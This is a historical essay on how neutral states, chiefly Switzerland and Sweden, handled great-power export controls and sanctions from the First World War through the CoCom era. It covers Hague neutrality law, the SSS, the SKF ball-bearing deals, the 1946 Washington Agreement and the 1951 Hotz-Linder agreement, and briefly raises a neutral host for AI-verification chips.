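# How Neutral States Have Behaved Under Export-Control and Sanctions Pressure

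## Neutrality in law, and how export controls reach a neutral state

Neutrality is the position of a state that takes no part in a war between other states. International law attaches rights and duties to it, nearly all of which concern troops, territory and weapons rather than ordinary trade. Yet great powers have repeatedly pressed neutral countries not to sell metals, machine tools or electronics to an adversary, and have withheld their own supplies until the neutrals agreed. Switzerland, Austria and Sweden all faced this pressure in the twentieth century.

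### Permanent neutrality and a policy of neutrality

Permanent neutrality, which Switzerland and Austria have, is a standing legal commitment to stay out of all wars between other states. A policy of neutrality, which Sweden had until 2024, is a political choice to stay outside alliances, and a government can drop it.

Switzerland kept out of its neighbours' wars, with exceptions, from the 16th century on, long before its neutrality had legal recognition. The great powers recognised its permanent neutrality in a declaration on 20 November 1815, after the defeat of Napoleon. *Switzerland, International Law and World War II* (1997), a comment in the American Journal of International Law, treats that declaration as binding on both Switzerland and other states: Switzerland was to refrain from unneutral acts, and other states were not to invade it or interfere with its sovereignty. The Swiss government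 sees itself as less strictly bound. According to the Swiss Federal Department of Foreign Affairs' *White Paper on Neutrality* (1993), the country chose neutrality freely and may decide by itself to give it up. The drafters of the 1848 constitution deliberately left neutrality out of the article on the Confederation's purposes, because they saw it as a means to independence and could imagine having to abandon it.

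Austria became neutral within a single year, 1955, to end the occupation by the Soviet Union, the United States, Britain and France that had begun in 1945. On 15 April, in a political document known as the Moscow Memorandum, an Austrian delegation promised neutrality on the Swiss model. This made possible the State Treaty of 15 May and the withdrawal of the four armies. On 26 October, the first day without foreign troops, parliament passed a constitutional law on neutrality. Helmut Tichy, legal adviser to the Austrian foreign ministry, stresses in *Austria's Permanent Neutrality* that the promise was a political precondition of the treaty and not a legal term of it, so Austria too may interpret its neutrality for itself, or end it. The *Constitutional Law on the Neutrality of Austria* (1955) has two short articles, which rule out military alliances and foreign bases but do not mention trade.

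Sweden never made a commitment of this kind. King Karl XIV John declared the country neutral in 1834, after it had lost Finland to Russia, as Newsday recalled when the policy ended. Sweden applied to join NATO on 18 May 2022, three months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and became a member on 7 March 2024, according to the Swedish government's *Historical relations between Sweden and NATO*. Zander (2025) doubts that Swedish neutrality was ever as constant as Swedes liked to think.

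The legal form of neutrality makes some difference in peacetime, because a permanent neutral must not do anything then that would stop it from meeting its duties in wartime. The Swiss Federal Department of Foreign Affairs, in *Neutralitätsrecht, Neutralitätspolitik & Neutralitätspraxis* (2026), gives two examples: joining an alliance with a duty of mutual defence, and allowing foreign forces to be stationed on the neutral's territory. Its examples do not include economic ties, however unequal.

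### What the Hague Conventions require

The law of neutrality is the set of international rules that bind neutral states during a war between others. Its core is Hague Convention V, on land war, and Hague Convention XIII, on naval war, both signed at The Hague on 18 October 1907. Together they set three rules for trade in arms.

A neutral government may not itself supply a belligerent with warships, ammunition or "war material of any kind whatever". This ban is in the naval convention, to which landlocked Switzerland is also a party. Under Article 7 of the land convention, published by the International Committee of the Red Cross as *Convention (V) respecting the Rights and Duties of Neutral Powers and Persons* (1907), a neutral "is not called upon to prevent" private firms from exporting arms, or anything else an army or fleet can use. If the government restricts such exports, Article 9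 requires it to apply the restriction impartially to both belligerents. Switzerland must therefore either let its arms makers sell to both sides or hold both to the same limits.

A neutral state can apply the same rules to every belligerent and still supply one side more than the other. In the First World War the United States, then neutral, allowed arms sales to all belligerents, but the British navy controlled the sea. Robert Lansing, the American secretary of state, told the Austro-Hungarian ambassador that if few arms reached Germany or Austria, those countries could take the matter up with the Royal Navy.

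The scope of the equal-treatment rule is less settled than the rule itself. In 1993 the Swiss Federal Department of Foreign Affairs confined it to goods intended by their nature "exclusively or essentially for military purposes". Its more recent test is whether a good affects the ability to fight in the particular war. The department's *Neutralität und Ausfuhr von Kriegsmaterial* (2026) explains that, under this test, equipment for ground troops can be irrelevant to a purely naval war, while a civilian product such as a drone can be relevant. The rule has even covered oil. During the Kosovo conflict of 1998–99, Switzerland stayed out of the European Union's oil embargo on Yugoslavia because Yugoslavia had no oil of its own and its ability to keep fighting depended directly on imports. The department's *Neutralität und Sanktionen* (2026) gives this as its example of a sanction to which neutrality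 law did apply. A maker of advanced chips therefore cannot assume that a civilian label keeps its product outside the rule once a war has started.

### Why the law leaves embargoes alone

These duties begin only with a war between states. For Switzerland, the conflict must reach a certain duration and intensity. Austria's threshold, as Tichy states it, is higher. The states must have broken off all peaceful relations, and at least one must intend to use force on a comprehensive scale. Neither country counts civil wars. The Swiss government relied on this when critics asked why Swiss weapons could go to Saudi Arabia but not to Ukraine. It replied in *Questions and answers on Switzerland's neutrality* (2022) that the fighting in Yemen was an internal conflict, so the law of neutrality did not apply. The law also does not apply to military operations that the UN Security Council has authorised.

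The Cold War was not a war in this sense, so an embargo in peacetime raised no question of neutrality law. Even in wartime, the law neither requires nor forbids economic sanctions. A neutral that joins an embargo on one belligerent's banks, luxury goods or timber has no duty to treat the other belligerent the same way, because the duty of equal treatment covers only war-relevant goods.

The Swiss and Swedish governments nevertheless saw the West's Cold War embargo as a political danger to their neutrality. A neutral state has to persuade both camps in peacetime that it will stay out of a war, and a country that enforces one camp's embargo looks like a member of that camp. *No room for neutrality?* (Jensen-Eriksen 2019) shows that Switzerland and Sweden were legally free to join the embargo organisation but refused for this reason. The Swiss warned as early as 1949 that if their talks with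 the Americans became public, they would have to deny any intention of cooperating. Swiss trade with the communist countries was worth little in money, but it mattered as evidence that Switzerland dealt with both sides.

By 1993 the Swiss government had reversed its argument and held that continuing to trade with a state under sanctions for breaking the peace would favour the lawbreaker and deprive Switzerland of the respect on which neutrality depends. Many Swiss disagree, and the Swissinfo article *Do sanctions undermine Swiss neutrality?* describes the core of the dispute as whether sanctions are a weapon of war or a means of preventing it. On 27 September 2026 voters rejected, by 70.15 to 29.85 percent, an initiative that would have barred Switzerland from sanctioning belligerents unless the United Nations had done so first, according to the Swiss Federal Department of Foreign Affairs'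 *Neutrality* (2026).

In the White Paper of 1993, the Swiss Federal Department of Foreign Affairs also acknowledged that once Austria had joined the European Union, Switzerland "would be unable to ignore economic sanctions imposed by the Union". The Union would then surround Switzerland and could stop it from trading across Union territory with a country under sanctions. More than 70 percent of Swiss imports already came from the Union, and more than 58 percent of exports went there. Because these constraints were geographic and commercial, no interpretation of the Hague Conventions would ease them.

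### How a foreign control reaches a neutral firm

Suppose a Swiss company builds measuring instruments around an American processor and sells them worldwide. Switzerland has signed no embargo agreement and the company has broken no Swiss law, but the American government can still influence where the instruments go.

Its simplest tool is the export licence, a government's permission for listed goods to leave its country. The American seller must obtain the licence, but if officials in Washington refuse the application or do not act on it, the processors do not arrive and the Swiss buyer's production line stops. Officials can also attach conditions to the licence, which a company that needs the part will usually accept.

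The most common condition is a re-export control, the supplier country's claim to decide where its goods may go after the first buyer has received them. A Swiss company that builds an American processor into an instrument must still ask Washington before it ships the instrument to Moscow or Beijing. The company may have promised this in writing, and the Swiss government may have backed the promise with an import certificate, which confirms that the goods will enter Switzerland and not leave without permission. American rules can also cover foreign-made products that contain enough American parts or were made with American technology. American officials have no police powers in Switzerland, but they can rely on the company to comply while it wants more processors.

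These controls affect civilian industry because they cover dual-use goods as well as weapons. Dual-use goods are goods and technology with both civilian and military uses. The US Office of Technology Assessment, in *Multilateral Export Control Policy* (1979), named jet engines, air traffic control equipment and computers as typical cases. The instrument maker needs a licence even if it has never sold anything to an army, because somebody else could put its product to military use. Dual-use controls also apply in peacetime and can single out particular destinations, whereas the equal-treatment rule of 1907 applies only in wartime.

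A company might try to avoid American export controls by designing its product without American parts, but secondary sanctions can still reach it. These are penalties that a state threatens against foreign firms for dealing with its sanctioned targets. The United States, for example, can threaten to cut a firm off from the American market or from payments in dollars. The company then has to choose between its customer in the sanctioned country and its bank, and most exporters would readily keep the bank.

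None of these tools requires the neutral government's consent, and the law of neutrality does not protect it from them. The conventions forbid the invasion of a neutral's territory and recognise its right to trade, but no article obliges another state to sell it anything.

### CoCom

The largest peacetime system of such controls was the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, through which the United States and its allies restricted strategic exports to communist countries until 1994. The United States tightened its own controls in 1948 and wanted its allies to do the same, because a buyer refused by one supplier could order from another. The founders agreed on the framework in Paris in November 1949, and the committee began work on 1 January 1950.

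The committee's first members were the United States, Britain, France, Italy, the Netherlands, Belgium and Luxembourg. Norway, Denmark, Canada and West Germany joined within months, Portugal in 1952, and Japan, Greece and Turkey in 1953. No treaty bound the members, and the US Office of Technology Assessment doubted that a written agreement had ever existed. The committee had no power to enforce its decisions, but at the start it had American money behind it. In 1949 American aid to Western Europe was almost $6.3 billion, while all of Western Europe's trade with the East was about $1.8 billion. Washington later threatened, in the Battle Act, to cut off aid to any country that exported forbidden goods, but it never carried out the threat.

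CoCom kept separate lists for munitions, atomic energy and industrial goods. Members argued over the industrial list because it contained the dual-use goods. They agreed not to sell the most sensitive of these goods to the communist bloc, to sell others only in fixed quantities, and to monitor and report how the buyer used the rest. The embargo list grew from 86 items in November 1949 to 285 in January 1952, during the Korean War, and had shrunk to 118 by July 1958. A government that wanted to let one of its firms sell a forbidden item brought the case to a weekly meeting in Paris. Decisions had to be unanimous, so any member could block the sale.

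Neutral states did not belong to CoCom and had no vote on its lists. Its members still discussed them constantly, because Switzerland and Sweden could make many of the things that members had stopped selling. In the early 1950s, as Jensen-Eriksen recounts, Czechoslovak officials worked hard to buy forbidden goods through both countries. Such purchases supplied the East and also weakened support for the controls, since the European members saw little point in giving up sales that a neutral competitor would pick up. The allies therefore pressed the neutrals for "parallel" controls, and largely got them. Switzerland first held its strategic exports to the East at their usual level, the *courant normal*, and then accepted tighter limits in the unwritten Hotz-Linder agreement of 1951.

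### Treaty chips and the appeal of a neutral host

The same problem may arise in a new industry. A treaty chip is a chip made to verify compliance with an AI agreement, and rival states must all be able to trust it. China would have reason to suspect a backdoor in a chip made in an American factory, and the United States would have similar suspicions about one made in China. One apparent solution is a neutral host state, a country outside both alliances where a jointly trusted factory would operate. Such a state may also have experience serving both sides. Austria, for example, offered itself as a meeting place for East and West during the Cold War and became a seat of the United Nations. The Swiss government observed in 1993 that parties to a dispute have "a certain preference for states that can guarantee their impartiality", though it added that neutrality was becoming less important in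 such work.

Impartiality depends on what the host country wants to do, but a chip factory also needs production machines, design software and materials. A neutral country would have to buy many of them from firms subject to another country's export licensing. Does formal neutrality protect a sensitive industry from a great power that supplies it?

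## Trade controls on neutrals in the two world wars

In both world wars, Switzerland and Sweden needed supplies from both sides, and either side could cut them off. This may also be the only position in which a neutral can bargain. If both sides can hurt it and both need it, neither can press it too hard without losing something. Swiss and Swedish trade policy between 1914 and 1946 is a test of this idea.

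### Switzerland's two supervisory offices, 1914–1918

When war broke out in 1914, Switzerland needed coal and iron from Germany, and grain and metals from or through the Entente countries (Britain, France and Russia, joined by Italy in 1915). Both sides banned exports and made exceptions for Switzerland only if the goods would not reach the enemy. According to 1914-1918-online's *Société Suisse de Surveillance Economique (SSS)* (2015), Entente agents at the consulates kept an unofficial blacklist of Swiss companies that passed Entente goods to Germany or Austria-Hungary. Other companies could import only if they gave up that trade "voluntarily". Swiss merchants found this so unpredictable that they too wanted a formal agreement.

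The office for German goods, the Treuhandstelle (trustee office) in Zurich, opened first, in June 1915. It belonged to the Swiss foreign ministry. Pentmann (1919), in *Die wirtschaftspolitischen Normen des auswärtigen Warenverkehrs der Schweiz während des Krieges*, describes how it worked. German officials sent each export permit to the office, which investigated the Swiss buyer and released the permit only if it expected the firm to use the goods as agreed. It could demand a bank guarantee and send experts to inspect the firm's books, warehouses and workshops.

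The Entente obtained a more elaborate arrangement, the Société Suisse de Surveillance économique (SSS), which began work on 18 November 1915. The SSS was formally a private association, but the Swiss government had prompted its creation, gave it an initial 100,000 francs and approved its members.

A Swiss firm that wanted Allied copper first had to join the import syndicate for its trade, because the SSS supplied nobody outside a syndicate once one existed. The firm accepted the SSS's conditions on how it would use the metal and paid a deposit to the syndicate, which had itself paid one to the SSS. Nobody could load the cargo until the SSS had consented. The copper was addressed to the SSS, which passed it to the syndicate to divide among its members. From then on, SSS inspectors could examine the firm's plant and books at any time. There were 51 syndicates, and the SSS list covered 805 of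 roughly 1,160 Swiss tariff headings in full and others in part.

The basic rule barred the re-export of SSS goods and anything made from them. A manufacturer could sell a product to Germany if the SSS material in it was inessential and made up no more than 2 percent of its value, but this exception did not cover war materiel. Typically Swiss goods such as watches, chocolate and embroidery had a separate exception, though some were subject to quotas that the Entente kept reducing. Arms makers could supply both sides, but only with each side's own metal, so the country that supplied the copper also received the munitions. American re-export controls now work in a similar way.

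Both offices could fine offenders on their own authority. The SSS employed about 500 people at its height and had fined about forty companies by 1918. That low figure could mean that firms obeyed or that smugglers went undetected. The Allies wanted tougher measures. *The Minister in Switzerland (Stovall) to the Secretary of State* reports that in August 1918 the Swiss government was objecting to a formal Allied blacklist, arguing that it endangered Swiss neutrality and that the SSS's penalties were already sufficient.

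Germany's controls were looser at first, which 1914-1918-online attributes to the Central Powers' smaller resources. But Germany could see what its enemies had obtained, and in an agreement of 15 May 1918 it insisted on an office modelled on the SSS. This office, the Schweizerische Treuhandstelle, opened on 15 July. It even controlled goods that contained nothing German if a Swiss factory had made them with German coal. The factory could sell these goods to an Entente country only if it proved that the country had replaced the coal. The office closed after the armistice in November, before most of its planned syndicates existed.

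The Swiss joked that SSS stood for "Souveraineté Suisse suspendue" (Swiss sovereignty suspended). Their government's minutes of 12 June 1939, published in the collection of Swiss diplomatic documents (Dodis, *Überwachung der Ein- und Ausfuhr im Kriegsfall*, 1991), describe both offices as clumsy, imposed from abroad and full of foreign delegates. The ministers decided that the state should prepare its own controls for the next war and run them itself, and the foreign ministry suggested penalties severe enough to leave foreigners no reason to interfere.

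### Coal and grain in exchange for credit

Switzerland submitted to all this to keep its factories running, but it could offer Swiss francs in return, which both camps were short of. In August 1917 Germany agreed to license 200,000 tonnes of coal and 19,000 tonnes of iron and steel a month, and Switzerland agreed to lend it about 20 million francs a month. Germany promised export permits and its best efforts but did not guarantee delivery of the coal, so the Swiss tied the loan to what their own customs officers counted at the border. If no more than 74,000 tonnes arrived in a month, Germany received no credit. Above that, the rate rose in steps to 100 francs for every tonne as deliveries approached 200,000.

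The Swiss made a similar bargain with France in December 1917, with advances that grew as more freight came through by rail. That month the United States, by then in the war, promised Switzerland 240,000 tonnes of bread grain, to be delivered before the next harvest. Deliveries again fell short of promises, and the Swiss government soon complained that the freight through France was quite inadequate.

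Pentmann thought the results justified the agreements. Swiss exports rose from 1,357 million francs in 1913 to 2,448 million in 1916, when the country had its first trade surplus. Much of that increase came from inflation and temporary war business, as Pentmann admitted. Swiss output fell steeply in the last two years of the war, but trade with both camps continued. Switzerland stayed supplied because both sides needed it, but it had to satisfy two sets of inspectors, and each side used the other's terms as a reason to tighten its own.

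### Courant normal and the blacklists of 1939–1945

In the Second World War, Switzerland invoked the principle of *courant normal*, or normal flow of trade, with both sides. Under this principle, a neutral keeps its trade within the quantities of an earlier period, so that it neither joins an embargo nor profits from one. The clearest official definition is one that Swiss diplomats gave Britain in 1966, during the sanctions on Rhodesia (Dodis 2011). Each importer could bring in up to the amount it could prove it had imported in the reference period. The diplomats called this "a notion of long standing in Swiss trade policy".

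In wartime, the principle means that trade with each belligerent should keep its pre-war proportions. Halbheer argues in *To Our American Friends*, a defence of Swiss conduct, that international law demanded this. The Hague Conventions contain no such formula, and the formula favours whichever side was the bigger customer before the war, which for Switzerland was Germany. The choice of reference period also matters a good deal. In 1966 importers could use either 1964 or 1965 as the reference year, whichever suited them.

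In any case the war soon overrode the principle. After the fall of France in 1940, Germany and its allies surrounded Switzerland and could block anything going in or out. The British could stop Swiss overseas trade by refusing "navicerts", the certificates a cargo needed to pass the blockade. The Allies also blacklisted Swiss firms that did business with Germany without the Allies' tacit permission, shutting them out of Allied trade. Switzerland renegotiated its trade with each side about twice a year, and *Switzerland, International Law and World War II* infers that each side in effect consented to Swiss trade with the other.

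Both sides still needed Switzerland for its currency. After the United States and Germany froze each other's assets in 1941, the Swiss franc was the only international currency with which the Axis could buy armaments on the European market. The Allies also needed francs, for their diplomats and spies among other things, according to *Switzerland, National Socialism and the Second World War* (2002), the report of the Independent Commission of Experts, which the Swiss parliament and government set up in 1996.

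Switzerland's concessions, and who received them, changed with the course of the Second World War. In the first months, its arms makers sold mainly to France and Britain, which had ordered large numbers of Oerlikon anti-aircraft guns. Once Germany controlled the trade routes, it became the main buyer. In 1941, under German pressure, Switzerland banned the export of goods by post, which nearly ended the supply of small weapon parts to the Allies. After the German defeat at Kursk and the Allied landing in Sicily in the summer of 1943, Switzerland renewed its agreement with Germany on different terms. By the third quarter of 1944, arms exports had fallen to 10 percent of their 1942 level, and they stopped in September, when Western troops reached the border.

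On 8 March 1945, two months before Germany surrendered, the Swiss accepted most of what an Allied delegation under the American Lauchlin Currie had asked for. A British minister told parliament that the talks had covered the remaining exports to Germany, rail transit to northern Italy and looted property, as well as food and raw materials for Switzerland (Hansard, 1945).

Switzerland's loans in the Second World War did lasting damage to its reputation, though lending had worked very well in 1917. Swissinfo reported that the Independent Commission of Experts found Swiss trade policy had clearly violated neutrality, partly because state export credits had helped to finance the German war effort. A much more sympathetic comment in the American Journal of International Law considers the trade legal and unavoidable but accepts that the credits are open to criticism.

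### Swedish ball bearings

Sweden's most sensitive export was ball bearings, which almost every tank, aircraft and machine tool contained. The Swedish company SKF made bearings at home and through subsidiaries in Germany, Britain and elsewhere. Together these plants supplied about 58 percent of Germany's bearings and 31 percent of Britain's. Direct exports from Sweden made up only about 10 percent of German supplies and 15 percent of British ones. Sweden sold more to Germany but let the British use its territory to get their share past the German blockade.

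The Allies began by outbidding Germany. In November 1943 Dingle Foot, a junior minister at Britain's Ministry of Economic Warfare, told parliament that Sweden's surplus was for sale to anyone, including Germany, and that the Allies had placed large orders of their own (Hansard, 1943). A trade agreement with Sweden also capped deliveries to Germany in 1944. But Allied bombers had badly damaged SKF's big German plant at Schweinfurt, which, as Time explained, made the Swedish factories more valuable to Germany. The U.S. State Department worried that Germany would take most of its annual allowance in the first few months and wanted Sweden to spread the deliveries evenly.

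By the spring of 1944 the ceilings no longer satisfied Washington, but the Swedish government would not go further, so the Americans approached SKF directly. In May they sent Stanton Griffis to Stockholm with authority to spend 30 million dollars on the company's entire output, according to Papers Past's *Swedish Ball-Bearings*, a wartime press report. At the same time General George Marshall, the US Army chief of staff, asked for an investigation of SKF's Philadelphia subsidiary. The army intended to seize it if evidence of German control was found, the Evening Post's *Ball Bearings Firm* (1944) reported.

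SKF gave way, and on 13 June, a week after the Normandy landings, the Associated Press reported a "very substantial reduction" in its deliveries to Germany (*Swedish Ball-Bearings*, Otago Daily Times, 1944). The deliveries did not stop entirely. When a member of parliament asked Foot two weeks later whether they had ended, Foot answered "I did not say that" (Hansard, 1944).

SKF stopped all exports of bearings to Germany on 12 October 1944, after the company and Erik Boheman, a senior official in the Swedish foreign ministry, had asked the Allies to threaten it. Johnson, in *The Minister in Sweden (Johnson) to the Secretary of State*, sent Washington the wording they wanted. If SKF did not stop these exports within a week, the Allies would blacklist it, block its exports to other countries even after the war, and seize its property in any territory they controlled. SKF was already preparing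 to stop, so the letter probably served to show that it had acted under duress.

The U.S. State Department held that the Griffis agreement had ended on 12 October and that the United States owed SKF no compensation for sales lost after that date.

The Swedish case fits the idea of balanced dependence fairly well, since Sweden held out while Germany was strong and yielded as it weakened. But SKF was more exposed to American pressure than Sweden was, because it owned a factory in Philadelphia and hoped to sell to the Allies after the war. The Americans could use both against it without any concession from the Swedish government.

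### The Washington Agreement of 1946

After Germany surrendered, only the Allies could still hurt Switzerland. If a neutral can bargain only when there are two opposing blocs, Switzerland should then have had to accept whatever the Allies asked.

The Allies could press Switzerland because the United States had frozen about 1.5 billion dollars of Swiss assets and many Swiss companies were still on the blacklists. In return for lifting these measures, the United States, Britain and France wanted German property in Switzerland for reparations, as well as gold that Germany had looted and sold to the Swiss National Bank. Talks began in Washington in March 1946. Walter Stucki, who led the Swiss delegation, told the government in Bern that the Allies could make life "quite miserable" for the country, according to Dodis' *The Washington Agreement of 1946*.

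The American intelligence service also had a source close to the Swiss foreign ministry, according to the US government's history of the talks, *The Allied-Swiss Negotiations at Washington, March-May 1946*. In March the source reported that the foreign minister and most of the government thought it "indispensable" to grant the Allied claims. But Stucki conceded almost nothing in the talks, and the head of the intelligence service complained that everything the Swiss delegation said contradicted the reports. By mid-April Stucki suspected that the Americans had a source in Bern. The Americans knew that the Swiss government was willing to settle, but not how small a settlement it would hold out for.

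In late April the Allies asked for 130 million dollars in gold. The Swiss had informally offered 25 million, and Stucki broke off the talks. On 2 May he came back with a final offer of 250 million francs, about 58 million dollars, and an equal split of the German property. The Allies tried to raise the payment to 70 million dollars, failed, and accepted his offer. The two sides concluded the agreement on 25 May. Switzerland paid "without recognition of a legal obligation" and called the Allies' share of the German property a voluntary contribution to rebuilding Europe.

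Dodis describes the gold payment as only slightly below what the Allies had demanded. That is true of their last request, but their April request was more than twice as high.

Randolph Paul, the chief American negotiator, said he would probably have advised rejecting the Swiss offer if the asset freeze and the blacklist had been certain to stay in force for a substantial period, because he thought the Swiss would then have raised it within months. But Britain refused to keep its blacklist beyond 30 June. It needed the money from its coal sales to neutrals too badly to risk a trade war, and business pressure to lift the controls was growing in all three countries. Switzerland had room to bargain even without a rival bloc to turn to, because the Allies disagreed among themselves, at least one of them needed Swiss money, and the Swiss could wait.

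Switzerland continued to benefit from delay after signing the accord. *Implementation of the May 1946 Allied-Swiss Accord*, from the same US government history, reports that the United States released the Swiss state's assets in May 1946, the Allies dropped the blacklists in early July, and the release of private assets began on 30 November. Switzerland delivered the gold by June 1947, after a dispute over an exchange rate that would have reduced the amount it owed by about 800 kilograms.

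The German property took much longer. The Swiss refused to start selling it until the Allies fixed an exchange rate between the franc and the German mark, although the agreement did not require one, and France at first supported the Swiss. The Swiss government estimated that about 500 million francs' worth of property fell under the agreement, so the Allies could have expected about half, or 250 million. In 1952, long after giving up the blacklists and the freeze, the Allies settled for 121.5 million.

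## Secret embargo agreements with neutral states, 1948–1958

By 1948 Switzerland and Sweden depended far more on the Western bloc than on the Eastern one. They bought coal and farm products from Eastern Europe, but their factories needed technology and raw materials from the United States. This made it harder for them to bargain with both blocs, as Switzerland had done with the two rival blocs in 1917.

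The United States could withhold these supplies without passing a law against either country, because from March 1948 every American sale to Europe needed its own export licence (Niklas Stenlås and Mikael Nilsson, in *East-West Trade and the Cold War*, ed. Eloranta and Ojala, 2005).

American diplomats followed much the same sequence in Stockholm and Bern. They first asked for controls parallel to CoCom's. When the reply did not satisfy them, the United States slowed or stopped licences for the country's firms, and the talks ended in an understanding that neither government published. The secrecy mattered little to the Americans, because they wanted the goods stopped and did not need the neutrals to admit they were helping.

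### Sweden's promises of 1950 and 1951

Sweden made its first concessions in return for Marshall aid, the American programme for rebuilding Europe. A 1948 American law allowed officials to deny any assistance that would add to the Soviet bloc's military strength, and these officials wanted to inspect Swedish factories to check that goods bought with aid had not gone to the bloc. Dag Hammarskjöld, a senior Swedish official who later led the United Nations, arranged for Swedish inspectors to do the checks and invite the Americans along on request. The Americans had no access to state-owned companies, so a Swedish agency made sure those companies bought nothing with American aid.

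In January 1949 Sweden took part in talks in Paris on joint Western controls but declined to join the system. Hammarskjöld worried that Sweden would then face the same restrictions as the Soviet bloc. He suggested widening the Swedish definition of contraband, which the government already controlled, to cover the embargoed goods. This would let Sweden follow the embargo in practice without accepting it in principle. The government issued a decree along these lines late in 1949.

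It is unclear how much the decree changed at first. According to Stenlås and Nilsson, the Americans told the Swedes that it worked better than the controls of many CoCom members. But in May 1950 the American ambassador complained of "only vague assurances" about how Swedish officials would apply it (Matthews 1950). Swedish trade with Eastern Europe was above its pre-war level and included ball bearings, and the embassy had to piece together the details. Matthews also wanted British support, but the British ambassador was more interested in settling a dispute over the Freja mines, even if the settlement sent more bearings to Czechoslovakia.

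By then the United States had begun to withhold or delay licences for Swedish firms. State Department officials hinted in April 1950 that Sweden's trade with the East was the reason. After the Korean War broke out in June, Swedish orders dropped down the American priority list. The Americans also reported that the Soviet atomic bomb programme was using Swedish equipment. Reclassifying such equipment as contraband hit the steelmaker Sandviken hard, because it barred exports to the West as well as the East.

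In October 1950 Sweden promised to prevent re-exports of Western strategic goods to the Soviet Union. It added that Swedish "war materials" went only to "traditional" customers, none of them behind the Iron Curtain. Swedish companies could still sell their own industrial goods, such as bearings, to the Soviet bloc, and the Americans kept delaying supplies to Sweden. Early in 1951 Walton Butterworth, the new US ambassador, told Hammarskjöld that case-by-case assurances were no longer enough.

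American officials understood fairly well why the Swedes held back. *Trade Between the Soviet Bloc and Sweden and Switzerland*, a 1951 memorandum by the Special Committee on East–West Trade for the US National Security Council, described Polish coal and coke as vital to the Swedish economy. Sweden could also buy some Eastern goods without spending dollars, and it hoped to be compensated for Swedish property that communist governments had nationalised. The committee advised against ending aid to Sweden, noting that Sweden had shown it was willing to cut strategic exports in its recent trade talks with the bloc, and that Western discussions with Sweden had made considerable progress, especially on bearings. In talks about pending American licences, Sweden was giving assurances that it would not export particular strategic goods to the East, wherever they had been made.

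On 15 June 1951 Hammarskjöld and Butterworth reached a general understanding. Sweden gave assurances that it would not re-export American strategic goods to the East, would avoid selling its own there "if possible", and would keep the embassy informed. Its existing trade agreement with the Soviet Union could remain in force until it expired.

Stenlås and Nilsson write that the two men signed a treaty, while Jensen-Eriksen calls the result an unofficial agreement. The Swedish government maintained that it had only informed the Americans of a policy it pursued independently, and that they could read this as a guarantee if they liked.

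The Swedish government instructed companies to refuse orders from communist countries for goods on the CoCom lists unless it had approved the sale. It also told them to hide the real reason for refusing and claim a shortage of raw materials or production capacity.

### SKF goes further than CoCom

SKF, the Swedish bearing maker that the Allies had pressed in 1944, had even more at stake. About a quarter of its exports went to Eastern Europe, and SKF estimated that 90 percent of these were bearings on the CoCom lists. More than a fifth of its total exports therefore depended on how it answered the Americans.

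A few months into the Korean War, the State Department told the Swedish foreign ministry that Soviet tanks in Korea had a special type of SKF bearing, used to mount the turret. SKF denied having exported any such bearings since the Second World War, though a plant in East Germany that it no longer controlled had made them. The Americans then said the bearings were a standard model instead. SKF conceded this was possible but thought the bearings could equally well be American, since the United States had sold bearings to the Soviet Union before the embargo.

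SKF gave way without settling the argument, because it wanted to avoid publicity and a blacklisting at all costs. It agreed to follow the CoCom lists, take no new Eastern orders for listed bearings and make no special bearings for Eastern customers. CoCom's members were still discussing whether to embargo bearings. The Swedish government had let SKF negotiate alone, as it had in 1944, and the foreign ministry now thought the company had conceded too much. SKF came to agree, and both began to argue that the same rules should apply to every Western country. The Poles concluded that the Swedes were "more Catholic than the Pope" after failing to get bearings in Sweden and buying them from NATO countries instead.

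### The Hotz-Linder agreement

The United States could not threaten to cut off aid to Switzerland, which received none and was a large creditor in the European Payments Union, through which Western European countries settled their trade balances, but it could withhold goods. In the autumn of 1950 the leaders of the Swiss Federation of Commerce and Industry, who played a large part in making trade policy, agreed that the country should introduce some controls of its own, if only to stop the Americans from harassing individual companies. In another chapter of the volume edited by Eloranta and Ojala, Klaus Ammann uses the federation's minutes to trace what happened next.

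In December the government decided to monitor trade in certain products, and in January 1951 it introduced import certificates. Heinrich Homberger, the federation's delegate and for decades a dominant figure in Swiss trade policy, then proposed to hold exports to the East at the *courant normal*, in this case their average over recent years. This satisfied Britain and France but not the United States, which stopped licensing exports to Switzerland of most goods on List I, CoCom's full embargo list. In April the Americans blocked 40 Swiss import requests.

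The Swiss ministers discussed a decree to monitor exports on 11 June, according to minutes catalogued by Dodis. They also invited an American delegation to Bern, so that Switzerland would not seem to be acting only under pressure. The Swiss described the meetings as conversations, but the Americans insisted on calling them negotiations.

The talks began in early July between Jean Hotz, head of the Swiss Division of Commerce, and Harold Linder, a deputy assistant secretary of state. Linder reported to Washington under the name of the American minister in Bern, and his first report, *The Minister in Switzerland (Patterson) to the Secretary of State* (Patterson, 1951), set out the Swiss opening offer. The Swiss stressed that they did not want to profit from other countries' embargo. They put their trade in List I goods at about 5 million dollars a year and proposed quotas at the 1949–50 level,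 which they considered normal.

Linder's delegation found that the offer would allow exports to grow. The Swiss wanted 5 million dollars of new orders on top of existing contracts, which came to about 6 million in 1951 alone. Exports that year could therefore reach nearly twice the "normal" level, which was itself well above the 1947–48 average of about 3 million. About 1 million dollars of the quotas was for goods that Switzerland did not produce and could only have re-exported, such as nickel and diamonds. The Swiss figures also left out part of List I. The Swiss, who had questioned about 900 firms, said that they had never officially received the whole list. The Americans thought this might be true but found such a lack of thoroughness "inconsistent with Swiss character".

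At the next meeting Linder rejected normal trade as a basis for discussion and said that the American objective was "no quota". The Swiss replied that an embargo was "impossible" because of their special position. The Americans answered that their position was special too, because they were fighting a war and taking casualties. Homberger asked what would happen to the American licences that Switzerland was waiting for, and Linder said that he could not possibly recommend them as things stood. They adjourned to let the Swiss consider, and later that day the Swiss asked to meet again. In the telegram of 4 July, Patterson reported the delegation's impression that American firmness had shaken the Swiss.

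The two sides reached an oral agreement on 23 July 1951. Linder dropped the demand for a complete ban and accepted a ban in principle, with exceptions in justified cases. The Swiss lowered their quotas for List I goods from a "normal" to an "essential" level. The List I allowance for the following year was 8.4 million francs, or about 2 million dollars, well short of the 5 million dollars in new orders the Swiss had first asked for. The allowance for List II, CoCom's list of goods under quota, was 65 million francs. These limits were still looser than those of the CoCom countries.

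In *Five events that shaped contemporary Swiss-American relations* (Wong Sak Hoi, 2024), Sacha Zala, the director of Dodis, says Switzerland avoided a formal treaty to preserve its neutrality on paper. André Schaller, who wrote the standard study of the agreement, considers the agreement compatible with neutrality. Ammann disagrees and thinks the question is irrelevant because, in Ammann's view, Switzerland had never been economically neutral. The change from normal to essential quotas counts against Schaller's position, because a neutral that cuts its sales to one side below the usual level at the other side's request is taking part in the embargo.

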